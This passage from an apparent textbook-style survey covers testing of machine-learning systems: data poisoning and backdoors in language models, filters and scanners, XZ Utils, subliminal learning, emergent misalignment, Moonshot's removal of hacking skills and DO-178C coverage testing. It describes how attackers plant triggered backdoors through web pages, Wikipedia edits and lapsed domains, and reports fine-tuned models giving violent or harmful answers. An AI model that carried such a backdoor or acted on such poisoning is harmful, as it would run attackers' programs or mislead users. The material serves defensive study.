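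Later measures also have problems. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines a leading one from 2023, which measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary. Suppose two tests produce outputs of 10 and −10 in a neuron. The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 100. Two more tests, with outputs of 5 and −5, reduce it to 62.5, so more testing has lowered the score. The measure's inventors dealt with this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In this example, it is 100 if the larger outputs come first and 62.5 if they come last.

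The measure also has no maximum, so a team can't use it to decide when to stop testing. This is a practical obstacle in aviation, where developers of critical software must show that their tests have exercised the program's structure.

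## Poisoning a language model with 250 documents

The data faults described so far were accidents. In data poisoning, an attacker places or alters training data to change how a model behaves. Research on language models has concentrated on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary testing is a poor way to find a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger. If the trigger occurs in one in a billion ordinary inputs, a tester needs about 3 billion randomly chosen inputs for a 95% chance of encountering it.

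### How a stranger's text reaches the training data

Developers take much of the text for pretraining from the public web, so anyone who can publish there may be able to influence a model. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed that for $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the pictures in either of two datasets that each listed at least 400 million. The attack was possible because many image datasets of the time were lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloaded the pictures separately. If the owner of a domain let it lapse, a stranger could buy it and change the pictures that later users downloaded.

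Volunteers undo most vandalism on Wikipedia quickly, but developers train on periodic copies of the site, and a copy keeps whatever each article contained when it was made. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker who edited articles just before they were copied could have altered 6.5% of the articles in a copy of the English edition, though limits on editing would probably have kept the real figure lower.

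After the researchers warned them, the maintainers of six image datasets published a hash for each picture, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file changes. Official advice on data security also recommends checking files against their hashes, but this can exclude a lot of web data. In one dataset, 2.9 million of the original pictures were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million matched their original hash. A user who required a match would have lost the other 1.8 million, most of which had probably just been resized or saved in a new format.

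Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training set. Nearly all the rest come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a reader's comment on a web page would end up in such a set. They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of the pages then passed the filters for language and quality:

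P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training set. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million, which they consider feasible with automated posting. They worked on stored copies of pages and posted nothing, so the estimate doesn't account for moderators and spam filters. Using the same method, they found that text in automated advertisements would almost never get in, because the extraction software doesn't pick it up.

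### The same number of documents at every model size

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the success of an attack depends on the percentage of the training data that is poisoned. Researchers used to state the amount of poison this way, which made large models look safe because even 0.1% of a huge training set is more text than most attackers could plant. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger.

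The larger models learned from more text, so the same 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens in all, made up a smaller share of it:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share from 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but did not work with 100. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger means the text is noticeably damaged, and 250 documents produced a rise of more than 200 even in the largest models.

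This differs from the bank's fraud model, where enough correctly labelled transfers would outweigh one wrong label. A backdoor's trigger hardly ever appears in clean documents, so adding more clean documents does little to weaken the association the model has learned. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the smaller share of poisoned documents in their training data.

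The percentage does matter for a model's overall quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share *ε* of the training tokens and measured Δ, the relative rise in the model's perplexity on clean text. The results roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ *C* × *ε*ᵃ

Ten times as much clean text makes *ε* about a tenth as large, so the damage falls by a factor of 10ᵃ. The exponent *a* varied with the model's size and the length of training. A simple argument predicts that it should be 2, because a little poison shifts the parameters by a distance proportional to *ε*, and the loss near a smooth minimum rises with the square of the distance. The measured exponents were not whole numbers. Halder and colleagues show mathematically that this can happen when rare examples carry much of the information in the data. They used more poison than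 researchers studying backdoors do, so their law describes a different kind of harm. A developer who monitors overall quality could notice widespread corruption and still miss 250 poisoned documents.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests, but included poisoned examples that taught it to comply when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

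The study's result may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The main round of K2-Horizon's pretraining used 58 times as many tokens as the largest model in the study. Producing gibberish is also simple to learn, and a more complicated backdoor might need more examples. In another experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. How quickly it faded depended on how the researchers had mixed the poison into the data, but they had too few cases to find a general pattern. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the fine-tuning that turns a model into a product.

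### Backdoors that survive clean fine-tuning

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, ran that test on models that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and nothing else, then took each model through three rounds of clean fine-tuning. The backdoor was meant to make the finished model download and run a program of the attacker's choice. The researchers gave the model 32 attempts at each request and counted the attack as successful if it worked at least once:

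| Parameters | Trigger that can occur in a user's own request | Trigger that the attacker has to plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Requiring only one success in 32 attempts is a lenient standard, although an attacker would have many attempts at a widely used model. If a single attempt works with probability *s*, at least one of 32 works with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)³². A result of 92.7% corresponds to an *s* of about 7.9%, and 13.1% to about 0.4%. The average success rate per attempt is at least this high, because the attack works better on some requests than on others.

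Ordinary benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five standard tests, and the clean model averaged 58.3%. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

Testing with the right trigger straight after pretraining would also have revealed little. The attack seldom worked at that stage because the model had not yet learned the format of a conversation with a user. The first round of clean fine-tuning taught it that format, and the attack's success rate in the largest model rose to 92.0%, then barely changed over the next two rounds. Fine-tuning on clean data therefore made this backdoor usable, whereas continued pretraining on clean data had weakened the one that Souly and colleagues planted.

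The two studies used very different amounts of poison. Hu and colleagues trained every model on 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% is 100 million tokens, about 240 times the 420,000 in the 2025 study. Their lowest rate, 0.0005%, is 500,000 tokens in 2,500 short documents, which makes a much fairer comparison. At that rate the attack worked on 1.4% of requests, down from 20.0% in a similar run at the full rate. This result comes from a single 4-billion-parameter model with the weaker of the two triggers. In a run with 20 times as much poison, the attack worked on only 0.8% of requests, so chance clearly affected these small figures. Because the total amount of training data never changed, the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share.

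It is also unclear whether larger models are always more vulnerable. Graf and colleagues planted a bias towards one company over a competitor, rather than a triggered action. After fine-tuning on clean data, their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the bias, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Clean training may correct a bias that affects many ordinary answers more easily than a response to a trigger that never appears in the clean data. Neither study tested a model close in size to today's leading ones.

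### Filtering 250 documents out of 100 million

Developers can try to remove the poison before training. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, tested a filter for collections of images paired with text. Averaged over 19 attacks, it removed 98.44% of the poisoned examples, a figure known as recall. It also removed 5.38% of the clean examples, which are false positives. Suppose a filter for web text did equally well on 100 million documents, 250 of which are poisoned:

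| | Poisoned documents | Clean documents |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 250 | 99,999,750 |
| Removed | 246 | 5.4 million |
| Left for training | 4 | 94.6 million |

The filter would probably stop the attack, because only four poisoned documents would get through and 100 were too few in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The developer would also lose 5.4 million clean documents and could hardly recover them by hand, because only about one in 22,000 of the removed documents is poisoned. The attacker could still get 250 documents through the filter by publishing more, but would need about 16,000 in the collection (250 / (1 − 0.9844)).

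These rates are only illustrative, and they overstate how well the filter would work here. They come from tests on images with text, often with a much larger share of poison. When Li and colleagues varied that share for one attack, the filter missed the poison at all four levels they tried below 5%. In the example above, the share is 0.00025%. The filter also removed 5% to 20% of the examples from collections with no poison. Removing most of the poison doesn't always help, either. In a follow-up test of another attack, the attack still worked 79% of the time after the researchers removed only the poisoned examples that the filter had found, compared with less than 2% when they removed all the poisoned examples.

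Filters for text have done worse. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied an attacker who contributes examples to a fine-tuning set to make the model reveal other people's contributions. With 50 poisoned examples, the share of other contributors' questions they could extract almost word for word rose from 2.38% to 8.84% in one model. The best filter they tried had an F1 score of 0.378, where a perfect filter scores 1. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, with recall, the share of poisoned examples that are flagged. The filter missed most of the poisoned examples, even though the researchers' standard set-up had about one for every 50 clean ones.

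Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish and other unnatural poison but kept about two-thirds of the false claims they had planted. Any filter that judges one document at a time will struggle with false claims in ordinary prose. Models can also pass on traits through harmless-looking data without any attacker.

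### Looking for a backdoor in the finished model

A developer can also examine the model after training. Safety training alone may not be enough. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors.

Microsoft built a scanner that tries to recover the trigger from the model. According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*, it caught 36 of 41 models (88%) trained to give a fixed response to a trigger. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but by the arithmetic used earlier for rare failures, a scanner that wrongly flags up to about 21% of clean models could still pass that test. The scanner also recovered working triggers for most models that wrote insecure code when triggered, where the bad output varies.

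An attacker with access to the finished model can insert a backdoor without poisoning any data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how changing fewer than ten neurons can do this in a capable model. Leading AI agents could spot the changes because the altered parameters looked unusual. This kind of detection may not work on a model trained on poisoned data, because the training algorithm sets all its parameters in the normal way.

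In 2022 the cryptographers Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that no scanner can reliably detect every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, they consider a dishonest company that trains a model for a client. The company can add a backdoor that the client won't find by testing any realistic number of inputs. Finding an input on which the model differs from an honest one would be as hard as forging a digital signature, which cryptographers believe to be infeasible. For some simple types of model, even a client who can read every parameter and the training data can't tell whether the model has a backdoor.

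The first of these results also applies to conventional software, since a programmer could write code that waits for a secret signature. But someone who read the code would see the check, unless the programmer had disguised it well. The second result is more troubling for trained models, though so far it covers only simple ones. Both results assume that the attacker controls the training, so they don't show that an outsider with 250 web documents could create an undetectable backdoor. Microsoft's scanner suggests that many of the backdoors researchers plant today can be found.

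Since neither filters nor scanners are certain to work, Hu and colleagues favour checking what the model does. Their backdoor has to run a command whatever the trigger is, so conventional software around the model can block risky commands, require a person to confirm them or limit the damage they can do. This protects against harmful actions better than against biased or false answers, which look like normal output.

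### Can unlearning replace retraining?

The obvious way to repair a poisoned language model is to delete the poisoned documents and repeat the pretraining, which takes weeks or months. Machine unlearning is meant to achieve the same result with less computation, by making a model behave as if it had never seen certain examples.

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) describes a method that guarantees a training example's influence is removed completely. The developer splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each part and combines the models' answers. To remove an example, the developer retrains only the model that learned from it. This works well when one person asks a company to delete a record, but it would save little retraining after a poisoning attack. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random over 20 parts, every part will almost certainly contain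 at least one, and the developer will have to retrain all 20 models. Developers also don't normally build large language models this way.

Other methods adjust the parameters of the finished model, with no guarantee that the result matches a retrained one. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested several of these methods on image classifiers and language models. The methods failed to remove the effects of the poisoned data, even with a lot of computing time.

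All of these methods need a list of the examples to forget, and after an attack on web data the developer may not have one. Further training on clean data doesn't need a list, but in one of Souly and colleagues' experiments it weakened the backdoor but didn't remove it, and clean fine-tuning failed to remove the backdoors in Hu and colleagues' models. A developer who knows the trigger can easily test whether a repair has worked. If the developer doesn't know it, a model that still has its backdoor can give the same answers in every test as one that has lost it.

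Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that it can be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it when the task has a suitable mathematical structure. Ordinary language has no known structure of that kind.

### The XZ Utils backdoor of 2024

Attackers put backdoors into conventional software too. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* contrasts code, "which can be inspected", with datasets and parameters, which developers often treat as black boxes. The attack on XZ Utils, a free compression program included in most versions of Linux, shows how much that difference matters.

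Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years doing useful work on the project and became one of its maintainers. In February and March 2024, Tan released versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, which contained a backdoor. On some Linux systems, it would have let the holder of a secret key run commands through SSH, the program administrators use to log in to computers remotely.

Code review did not stop the attack. Tan hid most of the malicious program in what looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the release package but not in the public repository, where other programmers normally read the code. Release packages often contain extra files generated by tools, so the script attracted no attention. Still, a reviewer who compared the package with the repository could have found it. Someone reviewing a pretraining set has no reference copy to compare it with, and no team could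 read trillions of tokens. Even a reviewer who came across one of the 250 documents might not recognize it as poison.

Digital signatures did not help either. A signature proves who released a file and that nobody has changed it since. Tan was a maintainer, so the signatures on the malicious releases were genuine. *AI Security Incident Case*, by the security company NSFOCUS, describes a similar attack in June 2026, in which the Miasma worm's operators took over publishing credentials and released malicious versions of 32 software packages with valid integrity signatures. Similarly, hashes can show that a training document hasn't changed since a dataset's maintainers listed it, but not that it was harmless at the time.

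Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the XZ backdoor in late March 2024 while testing a database. He noticed that SSH logins were taking about half a second longer than usual, traced the delay to the compression library and found the malicious code. This was largely luck, and the backdoor might otherwise have spread to many more systems. The delay occurred because the malicious code had to do extra work. A poisoned language model, by contrast, performs the same calculations as a clean one, but with different numbers, so it takes no longer to run.

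The repair was simple after Freund published his findings. Only two releases contained the backdoor, so Linux distributors went back to an earlier version within days. A more recent attack put malicious code in two releases of a Microsoft programming library. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, identifies them as 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, so any user can check whether they have one. Developers of language models also save earlier versions during training. Going back to one helps only if they know when the poisoned documents entered the training data, and they then have to repeat all the training that followed.

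The conventional software was therefore not much better protected before anyone suspected a problem. Its advantage was that once someone did, people could read the code, agree on what it did and remove it without changing anything else.

### From poisoned models to conventional code

Programmers now use language models to write conventional software, so poisoning a model can also compromise the software it helps write. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and altered models can lead coding agents to run an attacker's programs. The security company AISLE demonstrated a less visible danger in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*. Its model correctly repairs security flaws in any project, but adds one extra line when the code belongs to the core of Linux. In the demonstration, the line only wrote a message to a log,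 but it could have done something harmful.

A test of the repair would pass because the repair is correct. The extra line is in ordinary code, however, so the usual methods for conventional software apply. A reviewer can ask what the line is for. Once found, it is easy to delete, but the model that wrote it will add it again the next time it works on the same project.

### Real attacks and experiments

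The studies described above poisoned only experimental language models, not products that people use. To look for signs that anyone had used their first method against two image datasets, Carlini and colleagues searched for web addresses that had changed both owner and pictures since the datasets came out. They found one, but its new owner was only showing advertisements.

Attacks on simpler models that learn from their users are better documented. Elie Bursztein of Google reported in 2018 that spammers had tried at least four times in a few months to mislead Gmail's spam filter by marking large numbers of spam messages as legitimate. The closest known case for chatbots is Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites that published millions of articles. The monitoring company NewsGuard found in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of its tests.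 This doesn't prove that the articles affected the models' training, because many chatbots search the web while answering and could have found them there.

A lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that attacks are rare. Banerjee, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that victims of sabotage are reluctant to publicize it and that nobody hears about the most successful operations. This applies to conventional software too, but attacks on it are regularly discovered because they leave signs such as stolen passwords, strange network traffic or slow logins. A backdoor in a language model leaves no such signs until someone uses the trigger.

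## Subliminal learning: traits passed on through harmless-looking data

Training data can carry a hidden fault even when nobody has tampered with it. Developers often train one model on the outputs of another, a practice called distillation. The second model can pick up traits of the first that no reader would find in the data. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this in their July 2025 paper, *Subliminal Learning*. In their main experiment, they told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also showed a preference for owls.

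### How a list of numbers passes on a preference

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download. The model that writes the data is called the teacher, and the one that learns from it is the student. The researchers gave the teacher an instruction such as "You love owls" and had it continue lists of random numbers 30,000 times. A filter discarded every answer that was not a properly formatted list of numbers, and the researchers kept 10,000 of the rest. They then fine-tuned the student, a fresh copy of the same original model, on those answers and asked for its favourite animal.

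A control student learned from numbers the original model wrote without any instruction about animals. Both students were trained on the same task, so if only the first student changes, the cause must be the teacher's preference.

The original study's strict filter removed 23% to 38% of the number data, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). Cloud and colleagues also found that traits, including a tendency to give harmful answers, could pass through computer code and written-out reasoning.

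The replication confirmed the effect for several animals and found a stronger one for politicians. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student of a teacher with a preference for Trump named him in about 78%. Van der Weijden and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to distinguish the control numbers from those of a teacher with a preference for pandas, but its AUC was 0.53, barely better than guessing. A more powerful detector might do better, and *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that identifies and prevents the transfer without harming the student's performance on its task.

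### Why the two models need the same starting point

The effect appears mainly when teacher and student start from the same or nearly the same parameters. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. A toy model with two parameters, *a* and *b*, both starting at 0, illustrates the idea. The model's liking for owls is *a* + *b*, and the number it writes is *a* + 2*b*. A developer makes the teacher by raising both parameters to 1, so its liking for owls becomes 2 and it writes the number 3.

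The student starts with *a* and *b* at 0 and is trained only to write 3. The learning algorithm changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the output, so *b* moves twice as far as *a*. The student ends with *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 1.2, which gives 0.6 + 2 × 1.2 = 3. Its liking for owls is now 1.8, nearly as strong as the teacher's, though its training never involved owls.

A student with different wiring writes the number *a* − 2*b*. To write 3, it moves to *a* = 0.6 and *b* = −1.2, and its liking for owls falls to −0.6.

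The general argument is short. Let *t* be the list of parameter changes that created the teacher, and *g* the list of effects that each parameter has on the number written. The student's first step is proportional to (*g*·*t*)*g*, where the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The part of that step that goes in the teacher's direction is proportional to:

*t* · (*g*·*t*)*g* = (*g*·*t*)²

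A square can't be negative, so a small step towards the teacher's numbers never moves the student away from the teacher's trait. If the student has a different starting point, its own list *g′* replaces one of the two *g*s, giving (*g*·*t*)(*g′*·*t*), which can be negative.

The theorem covers only one small training step, but training takes many. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) followed the whole process in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs that meant nothing. The teacher learned to recognize digits. The student, with the same starting parameters, learned only to copy the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It then recognized 55% of real digits, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

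On average, the student's steps pointed only very slightly in the direction that improves digit recognition. When the researchers removed that small component from each step, the student copied the three outputs just as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a more specific explanation for language models. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal calculations in a direction called a steering vector, and the student learns nearly the same shift. When the researchers kept the instruction but cancelled the shift while the teacher wrote its numbers, almost none of the trait passed to the student. One model's steering vectors also did little to predict another model's numbers, which fits the finding that traits do not pass between unrelated models.

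### How fragile the effect is

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, are the main sceptics. LoRA is a common form of fine-tuning that needs relatively few resources because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. In their language models, the effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained all the parameters.

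Whether a student showed its teacher's trait also depended on the wording around the question. One student was trained with an introductory line identifying it as ChatGPT. When tested with the same line, it mentioned the wolf, its teacher's favourite, in 97.9% of its answers about animals. When the line identified it as Qwen, the figure was only 0.9%.

Blank and colleagues also found the effect in language models only with LoRA fine-tuning, but the digit network shows that the basic mechanism doesn't require it. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the original results with its models depended on LoRA.

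Other studies disagree more about how common the effect is than about whether it exists. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* found it in all eight of its new tasks. In the replication by van der Weijden and colleagues, one of three models, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect, and some students became less likely to name the teacher's favourite animal. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) points out that demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of examples. That is far more than the 250 documents that can plant a backdoor.

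### Insecure code and harmful advice

Training data can also change how a model behaves on subjects unrelated to the data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with insecure code and gives no warning. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly and calling for the eradication of humanity. Its answers were harmful 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had picked for their interesting results, and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026).

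The most informative control kept the assistant's answers identical and changed only the user's request, which now gave a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, such as testing a security scanner (Giordani, 2025, *Re-Emergent Misalignment*). Models trained on this version passed the same questions. The original model had apparently learned something about what kind of assistant gives such an answer, as well as how to write the code.

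That control turned out to be less clean than it looked. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, a group that includes some of the original researchers, found that GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching version does give harmful answers when the question mentions an educational purpose. They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and asked the original eight questions in two ways. In one, they simply asked the question. In the other, they told the model to put its answer into a code template like those in the training data:

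| Question and training mix | Harmful answers, GPT-4o | Harmful answers, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question, up to 90% insecure code | Below 0.4% | Below 2.1% |
| Code template, 20% insecure code | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| Code template, 90% insecure code | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Further training on 10,000 helpful conversations didn't fully remove the problem, but a developer who tested only with plain questions would have thought it had. The result resembles a backdoor with a trigger that nobody chose.

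Replications show that many models are much less susceptible. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The models usually learned the coding task before the bad behaviour. In five of seven affected training runs, stopping early avoided the harmful answers and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

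In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, and the two newest barely changed. One of these may have changed little because LoRA applies to less of its unusual design. On average across the eight models, training on insecure code produced no harmful answers to the original eight questions, but it made the models' answers more discriminatory.

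Researchers still disagree about the cause. Giordani argues that fine-tuning wears away earlier safety training, because the fine-tuned model assigns harmful sentences about the same probability as the model did before safety training. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, treat the effect as ordinary generalization. They found that the closer a question was to the training data in the original model's internal representation, the more harmful the answer tended to be after training. Rewriting the data in a different format, such as turning bad medical advice into code, cut the rate of harmful answers by about half on average.

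Surface features can mislead researchers too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues seemed at first to repair a model with just 40 good examples, and further bad data no longer affected it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the bad data affected the model again.

### Why the source of the data matters

These experiments show that inspecting training data one example at a time can find bad examples but can't certify that the rest are safe. The owl-loving teacher's lists would pass because each is a valid list of numbers. A security scanner would flag much of the insecure code, but no one could tell from its report that a model trained on the code might recommend violence. In both cases the effect comes from a pattern across thousands of examples, and from how a particular model responds to it. *Reviewing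 Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) similarly concludes that filtering examples by meaning is not enough to stop traits from passing between models.

A developer therefore also needs to know which model wrote the data, what instructions it had, and whether it shares a starting point with the student. A provenance record can hold this information, but it won't reveal a trait in the teacher that nobody has noticed. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) cites work in which a trait was passed on through the selection of data, so the developer may also need to check any model used only to choose examples.

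Distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs, makes this a practical question. Fortune (2026) reported that the start-up Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to generate early fine-tuning data for its own model. The Decoder reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Hidden traits would probably not pass between such unrelated models, but visible faults would, because any student model can learn a false statement from the teacher's answers.

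Subliminal learning is a more realistic danger within one company, where a developer may use one version of a model to write training data for the next. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with further training, so the two share most of their training history. Data written by K3 for such a successor could meet the condition for subliminal learning. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly as each student taught the next. To suppress a trait, developers can keep the student close to its original behaviour during training, but *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stronger suppression also made the student learn less of its task.

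### A compiler that hides its own fault

Subliminal learning has a partial counterpart in conventional software. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that secretly adds a backdoor to the login program. It also adds the code that does this to any new compiler it builds. A programmer could read the source code of both programs and find nothing wrong, because the fault is in the compiler that translates them. Similarly, in distillation, checking the training data is not enough if the model that generated it is unsound.

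Thompson's backdoor, however, consists of instructions that an expert could find in the finished program. The expert could also compile the compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler and compare the results. In the lists of numbers, no particular number encodes the love of owls. Switching to an unrelated teacher should still help, for much the same reason that using an unrelated compiler does.

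Emergent misalignment has a weaker parallel in conventional software. A fault in one part of a program can damage another part, for instance by overwriting its memory, but an insecure login function doesn't make the program's help pages recommend violence. The damage usually causes crashes or garbled output, and engineers can trace it to the instruction responsible.

### Removing hacking skills from Kimi K3.1 Pro

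Developers can also use this dependence on data to control a model, by leaving out what they don't want it to learn. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot tried this before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, amid growing fear of AI-powered hacking. Removing a dangerous skill before release is especially attractive for open models, because developers can't recall the parameters once people have downloaded them.

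*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarizes Moonshot's account of how it noticed its model getting better at exploiting software flaws as training went on. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and security exercises in a later stage, and removed both but kept the general programming tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and compared it with a version trained without the cuts.

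The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model 81%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The older K3 had solved 33.3%. The cuts therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but they undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3:

(90.5 − 81) / (90.5 − 33.3) = 9.5 / 57.2 ≈ 17%

These figures come from Moonshot's own test, but comparisons with and without the removed data are rare and useful. This one shows that filtering can weaken a skill without anyone having to locate it among nearly 3 trillion parameters. It also suggests that most of the gain came from data that Moonshot kept. Finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same knowledge as finding it to attack, so a developer can't remove every source of hacking skill and still have a good programming model.

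This obstacle differs from the one in subliminal learning, where the filter couldn't detect the data that carried the trait. Moonshot could recognize hacking material, but ordinary programming data taught some of the same skill. The company also didn't start filtering until the later stages of training, so whatever K3 had already learned remained. Filtering from the beginning might achieve more.

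A company can stop a conventional program from sending email by deleting the code that sends it. Moonshot removed material from its model's training data, but the model still solves four out of five hacking tasks, and anyone who downloads it can train it further on the kind of material the company removed.

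## Aircraft certification: from checking code to checking data

Moonshot could not identify all the training data that had taught its model to hack. Developers of airborne software, by contrast, must show which requirement each piece of code serves and how they tested it. The American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published the main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, in 2011. The evidence it produces reveals very little when the software is a trained model, so regulators have begun to ask for evidence about the training data.

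### How DO-178C ties code to requirements

A camera system can help a pilot line up with the runway. A trained model finds the runway in the picture, and conventional code decides whether to display guidance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) includes such a system, from the Swiss company Daedalean, among the use cases in its March 2024 guidance on machine learning. Daedalean has also flight-tested one in joint research with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), according to Aviation Week's *FAA, Daedalean Study Machine-Learning In Avionics*.

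For the conventional part, developers write high-level requirements, then more detailed ones, then code, and record the links in both directions. They can then find code that no requirement calls for, and omissions, where a requirement has no code. The missing logic for duplicate names in the British flight-planning system was such an omission.

Developers derive tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests run. Code that no test reached points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that shouldn't exist. DO-178C has five levels, from A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to E, where it has no effect on safety. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires showing that each condition in a decision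 can change the outcome by itself.

Suppose the code should display guidance when the model has found a runway (A) and the pilot has either selected landing mode (B) or descended below 1,000 feet (C):

display = A and (B or C)

There are eight combinations of the three conditions, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | A: runway found | B: landing mode | C: below 1,000 feet | Display guidance? |
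|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. The right answer changes within each pair. If the programmer reversed a comparison, so that the code checks whether the aircraft is *above* 1,000 feet, the faulty program would still pass tests 1 and 2, which satisfy level B because they produce both outcomes of the decision. It would fail tests 3 and 4.

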